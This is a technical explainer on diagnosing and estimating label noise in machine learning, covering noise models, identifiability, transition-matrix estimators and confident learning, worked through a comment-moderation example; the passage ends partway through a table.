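# Diagnosing the structure of label noise from data

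## Models of label noise and what the data show

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a dataset, whether people or machines assigned them. Many machine-learning systems learn from labeled data, such as photographs tagged with what they depict, medical scans with a diagnosis, or pairs of chatbot answers with the better one marked. Statisticians have devised many methods for learning despite wrong labels. These methods assume something about how the errors arise, for instance that they occur at random or that raters confuse some categories more than others. Diagnosing label noise means working out from the labels which of these assumptions holds and how large the error rates are.

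Suppose a website has 10,000 user comments, and one of its moderators has marked each comment as toxic or harmless. Some of the marks are wrong. A comment's correct answer is its true label (or clean label). The moderator's mark is its noisy label, which may or may not match the true label. The website has only the comments and their noisy labels.

A noise transition matrix, T, describes the moderators' errors. The entry in row i, column j is the probability that an item of true class i receives label j:

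| | Label: toxic | Label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Truly harmless | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If 2,000 of the comments are truly toxic, these moderators will on average catch 1,400 of them, miss 600, and wrongly flag 800 harmless ones, for a total of 2,200 flags. Perfect moderators would also produce 2,200 flags if 2,200 comments were toxic.

A classifier works at a finer grain, predicting a label from each comment's features, such as its wording. The clean posterior is the probability of each true label given those features, and the noisy posterior is the probability of each noisy label. The matrix links them:

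P(noisy label j given x) = Σᵢ P(true label i given x) × Tᵢⱼ

A comment with a clean posterior of 0.6 for toxic has a noisy posterior of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. It is therefore more likely to be marked harmless, even though it is probably toxic. With enough data, the website can estimate the 0.46 as precisely as it likes, but it cannot recover the 0.6 without T, which it does not have.

### The noise models

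The models below run from the most structured to the least. A "flip" is a wrong label in a two-class problem.

| Model | Formula | Example among moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | P(flip given true label and x) = ε | A finger slips on one comment in twenty, whatever the comment |
| Class-dependent | P(noisy j given true i and x) = Tᵢⱼ | Moderators miss toxic comments more often than they flag harmless ones |
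| Bounded (Massart) | P(flip given x) = ε(x) ≤ ε_max < ½ | Sarcasm raises the error rate, but most moderators would still judge any given comment correctly |
| General instance-dependent | P(noisy j given true i and x) = Tᵢⱼ(x) | An insult in an unfamiliar dialect gets past nearly every moderator |
| Adversarial | At most κN of N labels are wrong, in any places | A few moderators agree to clear all attacks on one politician |

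Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed uniform noise in 1988. With two classes, the error rate ε has to stay below one half, because at one half a label is no better than a coin toss. With K classes, the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, ε/(K − 1) each, and the rate can go much higher. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) puts the limit at (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. The limit is this high because uniform noise is equivalent to replacing the label, with some probability p, by a random draw from all the classes, so some of the original signal remains as long as p is below 1.

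Class-dependent noise captures habitual confusions. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Single labels disagreed with the official ones about 18% of the time, and the workers mixed up trucks and automobiles far more often than most other pairs. For two classes, write α for the rate at which raters miss the positive class and β for the rate at which they wrongly assign it. The link between the posteriors then becomes

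noisy posterior = β + (1 − α − β) × clean posterior.

The usual condition is α + β < 1. When the sum is exactly 1, the clean posterior drops out of the formula and the labels carry no information. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) imposes the same condition on each item when the rates vary by item. One rate can still be high. Moderators who miss 60% of toxic comments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones satisfy the condition, because their rates sum to 0.65.

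Uniform noise is a special case of both class-dependent and bounded noise, and all three are special cases of general instance-dependent noise. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that class-dependent noise is not always bounded, because the flip rate for one class may reach or exceed one half. It falls under the bounded model only when both rates are below one half and the features determine the true label, as the bounded model assumes. Tsybakov noise lies between the bounded and general models. It allows flip rates arbitrarily close to one half, provided that few items have such rates. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) lists bounded noise as a special case of Tsybakov noise.

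If the bound of one half holds and human raters err independently, a large enough panel would label every item correctly by majority vote. This is a strong assumption. In the relabelled version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found some classes, including "shrew" and "streetcar", for which the workers' most common label was wrong.

Adversarial noise models limit the number of errors and assume nothing about their probability. A random process that flips 10% of labels on average will rarely flip more than 11% of a large dataset, so an adversarial model that allows 11% errors covers it too, whatever its pattern. Adversarial noise is harmful mainly because the adversary can choose where the errors go. Diochnos compares an adversary who may alter a label only when a coin toss allows it with one who picks the targets (he calls the first case "noise" and the second "poisoning").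 Against the coin-toss adversary, a learner that simply minimizes disagreements with the labels needs no more data than under uniform noise. The adversary who picks targets can make the same learner get one region of the data wrong by flipping just over half the labels there. This requires an error rate across the whole dataset of about half the region's share of the data.

### Why the choice matters

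Under uniform noise with two classes the link between the posteriors is ε + (1 − 2ε) × clean posterior. A clean posterior of one half maps to one half, and anything above it stays above. So the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones, a fact that *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) takes as its starting point. The same holds for the error rates of whole classifiers, where Diochnos gives the formula

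disagreement with noisy labels = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true error rate.

With ε = 0.2, a classifier with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 23% of the noisy labels, and one with 10% disagrees with 26%. Uniform noise preserves the ranking of classifiers but shrinks the gap between them, here from five points to three, so the learner needs more data to tell them apart. The sample size in Angluin and Laird's theorem grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)², which makes it about 2.8 times the noise-free figure at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

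Unequal class rates shift the decision threshold. In the moderation example α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so a comment with a clean posterior of one half has a noisy posterior of (1 − α + β)/2 = 0.4. A classifier that follows the noisy labels calls a comment toxic only when the noisy posterior passes 0.5, which happens at a clean posterior of two thirds. It therefore calls comments with clean posteriors between one half and two thirds non-toxic, although they are more likely toxic than not, and more data of the same kind will not fix this. This is why Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, wanted a test that distinguishes unequal rates from equal ones. The noisy posterior still rises with the clean one, so the comments stay in the same order, and anyone who knew α and β could correct the threshold. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent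 Corruption* (2016) extends the result about order to a broad range of noise that varies by item, but not to all such noise.

With bounded noise, the best classifier is again the same for noisy and true labels, but it is hard to find. Adversarial noise makes the search much slower. For linear classifiers on Gaussian data, *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) lists polynomial running times under bounded noise and running times that grow much faster under adversarial noise. Assuming too structured a noise model risks a biased classifier, while assuming the worst adds computation for protection that may be unnecessary.

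### Estimating, rejecting and establishing a model

It would be convenient to read the right model off the labels. The obstacle is identifiability. A parameter is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data fixes it, so that no two values of the parameter produce the same data, even with unlimited samples. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give a three-class example in which this fails for a single item:

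| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| T, row for true class 1 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 |
| T, row for true class 2 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |
| T, row for true class 3 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| Clean posterior (rounded) | 0.18, 0.59, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.17 |
| Noisy posterior | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 |

Raters recognize class 3 half the time under A and 80% of the time under B, but the labels for this item have exactly the same distribution in both cases. The same distribution could also arise without errors, if the clean posterior is itself 0.25, 0.45, 0.30. Such an error-free explanation is always available when each item has one label and the clean posterior is unrestricted, so showing that any label is wrong requires a further assumption.

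Assumptions rule out rival explanations, sometimes all but one. Suppose the noise is uniform and one of the classifiers under consideration makes no errors on the true labels. By the formula above, that classifier disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of exactly ε, and no other classifier has a lower rate. The lowest disagreement rate, measured on enough data, is then an estimate of the noise rate. Without the assumption of a perfect classifier, a lowest disagreement rate of 14% could come from 14% noise, from clean labels and a poor set of classifiers, or from a mix of noise and classifier error.

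People who say they have "found the noise model" may only have estimated the parameters of a model they assumed. A procedure built for class-dependent noise will return a matrix for almost any dataset, including one where the errors depend on the individual items, so the matrix is not evidence that the noise is class-dependent.

Researchers may reject a model by deriving a consequence from it and finding that the data violate it. Class-dependent noise implies that all images of one true class have the same flip rates, whatever they look like. Wei and colleagues divided the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters by visual similarity, then compared the workers' flip rates in each cluster with those of artificial class-dependent noise with the same average matrix. The difference was far too large to be due to chance (p of about 10⁻³⁶). This test is convincing, but it requires sorting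 the images by true class. Wei and colleagues used the official labels for this, which the website with its 10,000 comments could not do. Poyiadzi and colleagues need only one or more items that an expert knows to have a clean posterior of one half. They check whether the noisy posterior is also one half, as equal flip rates would imply.

It is hard to establish that a model of label noise is true, because a false model can also pass a test. The dataset may be too small, or the test may be unable to distinguish the model from its rivals. Every broader model that contains the one that passed also fits the data at least as well. When the test that Goel and colleagues built for bounded noise accepts a dataset, it certifies that the classifier it returns is close to the best available. That guarantee holds even for datasets that violate the noise assumption, so acceptance does not establish that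 the assumption is true. When the test rejects a dataset, either the noise assumption or the assumption about how the features are distributed may be wrong.

### Error, ambiguity and difference of opinion

So far every comment has had one true label. Suppose the website shows the comment with the noisy posterior of 0.46 to a hundred moderators, and 46 of them mark it toxic. The comment may be toxic, with 54 people having missed a slur. The text may be ambiguous, so that whether it is an insult depends on context that nobody has. Or everyone may have understood it but disagreed about what counts as toxic. All three explanations fit the same 46 to 54 split. A noise model treats all the disagreement as error unless the modeller puts some of the uncertainty into the clean posterior, and the modeller can't tell from the labels how much belongs there.

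*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an error as a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, while allowing that valid reasons can lead people to different labels. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations without names and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their own explanation. Of 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors by this test, and removing them left an average of 1.5 labels per item. In one pair, the first sentence put the price of a newspaper insert at "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the second said it could cost as much as $5. The annotator who had called this a contradiction withdrew the label, though two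 of the other three thought the explanation made sense. The method replaces ground truth with people's later judgement of their own work, which need not match the judgement of their peers.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same data and shows that the same labels can look like item-dependent or rater-dependent noise, depending on what one takes the truth to be. The paper splits the variation in labelling errors into parts due to the item, the annotator and the occasion. When it defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, items varied most in their tendency to attract errors (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, against 0.30 for annotators). When it defined an error as a label that its own author later rejected, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for annotators. Ambiguous items had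 about nine times the odds of an error on the consensus definition, but somewhat lower odds than other items on the personal one. The ninefold figure may overstate the difference, because the measure of ambiguity came from the same annotations.

Some CIFAR-100 images show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but the workers whom Wei and colleagues hired tended to answer "man", which counts as an error on the benchmark. The problem is larger for judgements of AI answers, because it is less clear what a true label would be. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of answers. They traced most of the disagreements to matters such as length, format and vague prompts, and only a minority to rater error. They could do this because they had obtained the individual judgements. According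 to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public preference datasets have either one annotator per item or a single aggregated label, so disagreement cannot be examined in them.

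## Estimating one noise matrix from one label per item

Most methods for estimating T from a single label per item assume class-dependent noise, so one matrix covers every comment. A later section deals with noise that varies from item to item.

The link between the noisy and clean posteriors follows from the two ways in which a comment can receive a toxic label: a moderator catches a toxic comment or wrongly flags a harmless one. With c for the clean posterior, and α and β again for the rates of misses and wrong flags, these have probabilities c(1 − α) and (1 − c)β, so

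noisy posterior = c(1 − α) + (1 − c)β = β + (1 − α − β) × c.

Because α and β are the same for every comment, the probability that a comment is labeled toxic is a linear function of the probability that it is toxic. It equals β for a comment that is certainly harmless and 1 − α for one that is certainly toxic. With more classes, an item's noisy posterior is an average of the rows of T, weighted by its clean posterior.

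### Reading the matrix off anchor points

An anchor point, in the usual sense, is an item that certainly belongs to one class. For such an item the average puts all its weight on one row, so the noisy posterior is that row of T. This gives a simple estimator:

1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels and have it output a probability for each label. This is the estimate of the noisy posterior.
2. For each class, find the item with the highest predicted probability of that label.
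3. Copy that item's predicted probabilities into the class's row of T.

With two classes, the second step finds the right items because the noisy posterior rises with the clean one whenever α + β < 1. With more classes, true members of a class must also be more likely to receive its label than members of any other class are. Suppose moderators choose between spam, toxic and harmless. They label 40% of true spam as spam, 30% as toxic and 30% as harmless, and they label 55% of toxic comments as toxic and 45% as spam. The correct label is the most common one for both classes, but the comment most likely to be marked as spam is a toxic one. The estimator would therefore use the toxic row in place of the spam row. *Dual T* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) observed that the search works well in practice with many classes but has no general guarantee.

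### What the range of the noisy posterior settles

Suppose the noisy posterior for toxic ranges from 0.15, for the mildest comment on the website, to 0.80, for the most blatant, and that these figures are known exactly. If both comments are anchor points, then β = 0.15 and α = 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

Nothing in the labels shows that they are anchor points. Perhaps the mildest comment still has a 10% chance of being toxic, and the most blatant only a 90% chance. The noisy posterior then rises by 0.65 while the clean one rises by 0.8, so the slope 1 − α − β is 0.65/0.8 = 0.8125. Extending the line down to a clean posterior of zero gives β = 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.8125 = 0.069, and α is then 0.119. Other assumptions give other rates:

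| Assumed range of the clean posterior | β (harmless comments flagged) | α (toxic comments missed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (anchor points for both classes) | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 0 to 0.9 (an anchor point for harmless only) | 0.150 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.119 |
| 0.15 to 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The noisy posterior cannot fall below β or rise above 1 − α, so its range caps the two rates at 0.15 and 0.20. Every pair of rates within those caps fits the data equally well, including no noise. The anchor assumption sets both rates equal to their caps.

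The caps are useful even without the assumption. A comment is probably toxic if its noisy posterior exceeds (1 − α + β)/2, and this threshold lies between 0.40 and 0.575 for all admissible pairs. The website can therefore conclude, without knowing the matrix, that a comment with a noisy posterior of 0.6 is probably toxic, but it cannot conclude this for a comment at 0.5, which falls within the threshold's range.

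Whether anchor points are plausible depends on the features as well as the subject. The clean posterior is the probability of toxicity given the classifier's input. If that input is only a comment's length, probably no comment is certain to be toxic. The noisy posterior then covers a narrow range, and the anchor estimator gives very high error rates for the same moderators. Richer features tighten the caps on these rates. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, call the anchor assumption strong and hard to check with only noisy data. Replacing it requires outside information, such as a few trusted labels for the most extreme comments, or repeated labels. Some methods treat the labels of an item's nearest neighbours as extra labels of the item itself.

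### The same problem as a mixture

Statisticians also group the comments by label and estimate the mix of true classes in each of the two groups, rather than how likely each label is for a given comment. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) takes its motivating example from nuclear physics. Detectors that count neutrons also respond to gamma rays, and the fission that produces neutrons also produces gamma rays, so nobody can collect a pure sample of neutron pulses. As much as half of a "neutron" sample may be gamma rays.

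The unknowns here are inverse flip rates, the probabilities of a true label given a noisy one. Let π₀ be the share of items labeled harmless that are truly toxic, and π₁ the share of items labeled toxic that are truly harmless. Bayes' rule converts these into the flip rates α and β, because the number of items with each noisy label is known.

Finding them is a case of mixture proportion estimation. Someone has samples from two distributions, F and H, knows that

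F = (1 − κ) × G + κ × H,

and wants the proportion κ without ever seeing G. As it stands, κ is not identifiable. If F contains 30% of H, one could equally say that it contains 20% and that the remaining tenth of F belongs to G. Blanchard, Lee and Scott dealt with this in 2010 by requiring G to be irreducible with respect to H, which means that no share of G, however small, is a copy of H. Then κ must be the largest share of H that fits inside F. This equals the smallest value that the ratio of F's density to H's density takes anywhere.

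The moderation example shows that this leads to the same place. Suppose 40% of the comments carry a toxic label. For the most blatant comment, the odds of a harmless label are 0.20 to 0.80. Correcting for the sizes of the piles gives a density ratio of 0.25 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.167, so at most a sixth of the harmless pile can be a copy of the toxic pile. The mildest comment gives 0.265 for the reverse. Each pile is itself contaminated, so Blanchard and colleagues convert these maximal shares, κ₀ and κ₁, with the formulas

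π₀ = κ₀(1 − κ₁)/(1 − κ₀κ₁) and π₁ = κ₁(1 − κ₀)/(1 − κ₀κ₁),

which here give 0.128 and 0.231. Out of 1,000 comments, the harmless pile of 600 then hides 77 toxic ones, and the toxic pile of 400 contains 92 harmless ones. That makes 385 truly toxic comments, of which the moderators missed 20%, and 615 harmless ones, of which they flagged 15%. These are the anchor estimator's rates. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, prove that with two classes, identifying the mixture proportions is equivalent to identifying the flip rates. They did not find an easy extension to more classes.

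Identifying both flip rates requires the truly toxic and truly harmless comments to each be irreducible with respect to the other, a condition that Blanchard and colleagues call mutual irreducibility. It is slightly weaker than the existence of anchor points. Two bell curves with different means and the same spread satisfy it. No value is certain to come from one curve, but the probability that it does approaches 1 far out in that curve's tail. If one curve is wider, the condition fails in one direction, because the wide curve has the higher density in both tails. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and means 3 apart, about 11% of the wide distribution could be a copy of the narrow one, and an estimator would count that 11% as label noise. With means 6 apart, this falls to about 0.1%.

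Blanchard and colleagues also describe the full set of solutions. For any two piles that differ at all, exactly one solution satisfies mutual irreducibility (given that π₀ + π₁ < 1). This solution, which they call "maximal denoising", has the largest total noise, π₀ + π₁. Every possible pair of piles has a solution that satisfies the assumption, so noisy labels can never contradict it, and a website that checks whether its data are "compatible with anchor points" will always find that they are.

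Blanchard and colleagues show that a procedure must choose the noisiest solution if it meets four requirements. It must give an answer for every pair of different piles, treat the two classes alike, and change its estimated proportions smoothly as the contamination changes. If it accepts two distributions as pure, it must also recover them after someone mixes them slightly. This is a good argument for a general-purpose convention, but it doesn't show whether a particular group of moderators makes that many mistakes. Someone who knows more about the comments may reasonably drop the first requirement. For example, a model that describes both classes as bell curves can justify a different answer.

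Even with irreducibility, estimation can be slow. Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved that no estimator of the maximal share converges at a fixed rate for all distributions, because the items that determine that share may be extremely rare. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, obtained a rate under an extra assumption about the distributions. Blanchard and colleagues get an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, if each class has some patterns that could not come from the other. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embeddings of Distributions*, aimed to provide an efficient algorithm with a proven rate, which they believed the field lacked.

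### Coping with a badly fitted posterior

The caps of 0.15 and 0.20 apply to the true noisy posterior, but the website has only a classifier's estimate of it. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama point out in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) that neural networks tend to be overconfident when trained on noisy labels, more so than when trained on clean ones. If the network's predictions run from 0.03 to 0.95, the anchor estimator returns β = 0.03 and α = 0.05. Both are far below the true rates if the anchor assumption holds. A common remedy is to use the item at the 97th percentile of predicted probability instead of the maximum, but Yao and colleagues object that choosing the percentile requires clean data or prior knowledge.

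Their own method, Dual T, splits the matrix into two that are easier to estimate. It introduces an intermediate label, which is the classifier's own prediction, and writes

Tᵢⱼ = Σₗ P(predicted l given true i) × P(noisy j given predicted l).

The anchor estimator supplies the first factor, without error if the anchor points are known, because the classifier's output is by definition the probability of the intermediate label. The second factor is estimated by counting what share of the items that the classifier assigns to class l carry label j. Suppose 78% of the comments that the overconfident network classifies as toxic carry a toxic label, and 17% of those it classifies as harmless do. The estimated chance that a toxic comment receives a toxic label is then 0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.75, which is much closer to 0.80 than the network's 0.95 was.

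Dual T does not assume an accurate noisy posterior. It assumes instead that once the prediction is known, the true label gives no further information about the noisy one. This is exactly right only if the predictions reproduce the noisy labels. If the posterior is fitted perfectly, Dual T does worse than the plain anchor estimator. The first factor would be 0.80 and 0.20 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, and the same sum would come to 0.66. Yao and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the error in the fitted posterior is at least as large as the errors from counting and from predicting labels combined. Dual T is therefore best seen as a correction for overconfidence, and it still needs anchor points.

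Volume minimization relaxes the anchor assumption, at least with three or more classes. Every noisy posterior is a weighted average of the rows of T, so all of them lie inside the shape whose corners are those rows, which is a triangle when there are three classes. Many triangles contain the same points, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) choose the smallest in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*. They train a network for the clean posterior together with a matrix T so that their product matches the noisy labels, and they penalize the logarithm of T's determinant, which measures the volume.

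They prove that this recovers T, given enough data, if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered" and each class's correct label is its most common one. For three classes, the possible clean posteriors form a triangle, and those of the items must surround the largest circle that fits inside it (a second, technical condition rules out some borderline cases). The circle touches each side of the triangle, where one class has probability zero, so the condition requires, for every class, some items that certainly do *not* belong to it. It does not require items that certainly belong to any class. For example, if the classes are spam, toxic and harmless, it is enough that some comments are certainly not spam and have a 70% chance of being toxic and 30% of being harmless, others have the reverse, and the same holds for the other two pairs of classes. This may be easier to believe than anchor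 points when raters can rule out one class but hesitate between the rest.

With two classes, volume minimization has no advantage over the anchor estimator, because a comment that is certainly not toxic is certainly harmless. The noisy posteriors range from 0.15 to 0.80, and the smallest interval that contains them is that same range, so both methods give the same estimate.

Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama use the fact that noise brings items' posteriors closer together. With two classes, two comments whose clean posteriors differ by 1 have noisy posteriors that differ by only 1 − α − β. Multiplying by T can never increase the total variation distance between two posteriors, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Total variation regularization therefore seeks the explanation that puts the clean posteriors as far apart as possible on average. Like volume minimization,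 it trains the network and the matrix together and never fits the noisy posterior separately, which reduces the overconfidence problem. Its consistency theorem assumes that the sample contains an anchor point for every class, but the method does not have to find these points.

Both methods make the same kind of choice as maximal denoising, because a smaller triangle and more widely separated clean posteriors each mean a noisier matrix.

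The benchmark results for these methods date from 2020 and 2021 and are now of historical interest. Yao and colleagues reported lower errors for Dual T than for the anchor estimator on most datasets, but not on small samples of CIFAR-100, where each class had too few images for reliable counts. Li, Liu and colleagues removed likely anchor points from CIFAR-10 by deleting the tenth of images with the most confident class predictions. They then changed 45% of the remaining labels, using one particular wrong class for each true class. Deleting the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 77% to 65% with Dual T and from 89% to 84% with volume minimization. In a test by Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama with no added noise, one version of their method estimated the average flip rate on CIFAR-100 at 22%, and another estimated it at under 2%. The two versions share the same regularization but update T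 differently, so the training procedure can matter as much as the assumption.

### Selecting a pure group instead of a single item

De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (September 2026) proposed replacing the single most confident item with a group in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*. For each class, they look for a set of items that nearly all carry that class's label, and use the label frequencies within the set as the row of T. If 80% of the comments in the "toxic" set carry a toxic label and 20% a harmless one, the row is 0.80, 0.20. The classifier doesn't have to output accurate probabilities, as long as it can pick out the clearest cases.

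Finding such a set is a problem of one-sided selective classification. A selection function accepts or rejects each item, and it should minimize the false discovery rate (the share of accepted items that do not carry the target label) while accepting at least a fraction γ of all items. De Juan and colleagues give two algorithms that both divide the noisy labels into two parts and repeat the following steps for each class.

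The threshold algorithm uses the first part to train a score that separates the target label from all others. It ranks the items in the second part by this score and tries every cutoff that accepts at least a set minimum number of items. It keeps the cutoff whose accepted items have the highest share of the target label and estimates the row of T from those items.

The cost-sensitive algorithm trains a series of accept-or-reject classifiers on the first part of the data. The penalty is 1 for accepting an item without the target label and c for rejecting any item, where c runs over a grid from 0.05 to 0.95. The ideal classifier for a given c accepts an item when its noisy posterior for the target label exceeds 1 − c, so a lower c makes selection stricter. The algorithm again uses the second part of the data to choose which classifier to keep and to compute the frequencies. It only has to put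 items on the correct side of a decision boundary, not rank them correctly, but in a timing test it took up to 43 times as long as the threshold algorithm.

The main theorem bounds the error for a selection function chosen independently of the items used for counting. With probability at least 1 − δ, every entry in row j satisfies

|estimate of Tⱼᵢ − Tⱼᵢ| ≤ Cⱼ × (Rⱼ + εⱼ) + √(2 log(K/δ)/mⱼ),

where K is the number of classes and

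- Rⱼ is the lowest share of items from other *true* classes in any set that covers a fraction γ of the data;
- εⱼ is the amount by which the false discovery rate of the learned selection exceeds the best possible one;
- Cⱼ is 2 divided by the gap between Tⱼⱼ and the highest rate at which any other class receives label j;
- mⱼ is the number of accepted items.

The first term is bias from impurity in the set, and the second is variance from counting a finite number of labels. Accepting fewer items usually makes the set purer but the count less reliable, so γ controls the tradeoff between bias and variance. If the impurity Rⱼ shrinks in proportion to γ, the best choice of γ gives an error of order n^(−1/3). The faster the impurity shrinks, the closer the rate comes to n^(−1/2), the usual rate for estimating a frequency.

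In the moderation example, with α = 0.20 and β = 0.15, the gap for the toxic class is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 and C is about 3.1. If the best available set is 2% harmless and the algorithm finds it, the bias term is 0.06, although the estimate actually shifts by only 0.02 × 0.65 = 0.013. With 2,000 accepted comments and δ = 0.05, the variance term is also 0.06. A website with 10,000 comments might accept only 50 of them at the minimum used in several of the experiments, one accepted item for every 200 labels, and the variance term would then rise to 0.38.

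That bound does not cover the choice of cutoff, which the threshold algorithm makes using the same items it counts. The theorem for the complete algorithm has a factor of 1,000 under the square root, so the variance term falls below 0.1 only after more than two million accepted items, compared with about 1,300 for the cost-sensitive algorithm. These results describe how fast the error shrinks and what it depends on, but they are poor error bars for a dataset of ordinary size. Users also could not compute the bound, because Rⱼ and Cⱼ depend on the true labels.

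The anchor assumption also enters through Rⱼ. If anchor points exist, Rⱼ goes to zero as γ does. If the clean posterior never rises above 0.9, Rⱼ never falls below 0.1, and the bias remains however much data the website collects. On the data that range from 0.15 to 0.80, even a perfect selection would give α = 0.20, when the true value is 0.119. The theorem adds a graded version of the assumption, in which nearly pure groups give a nearly correct matrix.

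De Juan and colleagues derive a similar bound for the anchor estimator, but this one includes the error of the estimated noisy posterior at a single point. In the worst case, that error shrinks only as n^(−s/(2s + d)), where d is the number of features and s measures how smoothly the posterior varies. With s = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data, compared with eight times as much at a rate of n^(−1/3). The new bound does not contain d, but it may still depend on d through εⱼ, since a good selection function can be hard to learn from many features. In the bounds for the two algorithms, learning error is also divided by γ, so very strict selection magnifies it.

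The experiments used four standard datasets with artificial noise, either uniform at a rate of 20% or "flip" noise, in which 45% of each class took the label of one particular other class. The table gives the mean absolute error per entry of T with the stronger classifier for each dataset:

| Noise and method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Letter | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform: anchor | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
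| 20% uniform: threshold | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 20% uniform: cost-sensitive | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 45% flip: anchor | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| 45% flip: threshold | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| 45% flip: cost-sensitive | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.045 |

The largest improvement is on Letter, a dataset of the 26 letters of the alphabet. The anchor estimate there was close to useless, because its average error of 0.044 adds up to 1.1 over the 26 entries of a row, and two rows can differ by at most 2 in total. Flip noise is harder for nearly every method, as the theory predicts, because the gap in Cⱼ shrinks to 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and Cⱼ rises to 20. Under flip noise, the threshold algorithm did worse than the anchor estimator on three of the four datasets, and both new algorithms did worse than it on Satellite, the smallest dataset.

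In further tests, the new algorithms' errors kept falling as the sample grew, at roughly the same rate as those of an "oracle" that started from the true matrix, while the anchor estimator's error levelled off. With 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and between 100 and 1,000 features, the anchor estimator's error grew with the number of features, while the others' errors stayed flat. De Juan and colleagues did not compare their algorithms with Dual T, volume minimization or total variation regularization. They expect difficulties when there are many classes, because each class needs its own classifiers, and when classes are rare, because a pure set is hard to find.

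They also suggest plotting the share of the target label against the number of accepted items. On CIFAR-10 the curve fluctuates at first, then settles on a plateau close to the true Tⱼⱼ, and finally drops as items from other classes enter. They recommend accepting items up to the end of the plateau. A pure group would produce a plateau under class-dependent noise, but a group of comments that each had a 90% chance of being toxic would produce an equally flat one at a lower level.

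## Confident learning: counting likely label errors

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed a method for estimating T under class-dependent noise. It uses a classifier's confident predictions in place of the missing true labels to sort most of the dataset into presumed true classes, then counts the given labels in each. The anchor estimator uses a single clear example for each row of T, and de Juan and colleagues use a small group. Confident learning also produces a list of individual labels that are probably wrong.

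### The algorithm

1. Split the data into parts (four in most of the original experiments). For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and use it to predict the probability of each label. These predictions are *out-of-sample*, because each comes from a classifier that has not seen the item's own label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of its label over the items that carry that label. This average, the mean self-confidence, is the threshold for the class.
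3. Assign an item to a presumed true class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, leave the item out. The table of counts, by noisy label and presumed true class, is the *confident joint*.
4. Scale the counts for each noisy label so that they add up to the number of items with that label, then divide by the size of the dataset. This gives the estimated joint distribution of noisy and true labels.
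5. Sum the joint distribution over the noisy labels to get the share of each true class (the prior), and divide by the prior to get T. List the items whose presumed class differs from their label.

The first step matters because a network trained for long enough memorizes wrong labels along with right ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with 8% to 58% wrong labels. After 40 passes through the data, the networks' predictions disagreed with at most 1.9% of the labels they had trained on. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) calls cross-validation an optional design choice, but predictions that repeat the labels cannot reveal errors in them.

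Here are ten comments with their out-of-sample predictions:

| Comment | Noisy label | Predicted toxic | Predicted harmless | Presumed true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | toxic | 0.90 | 0.10 | toxic |
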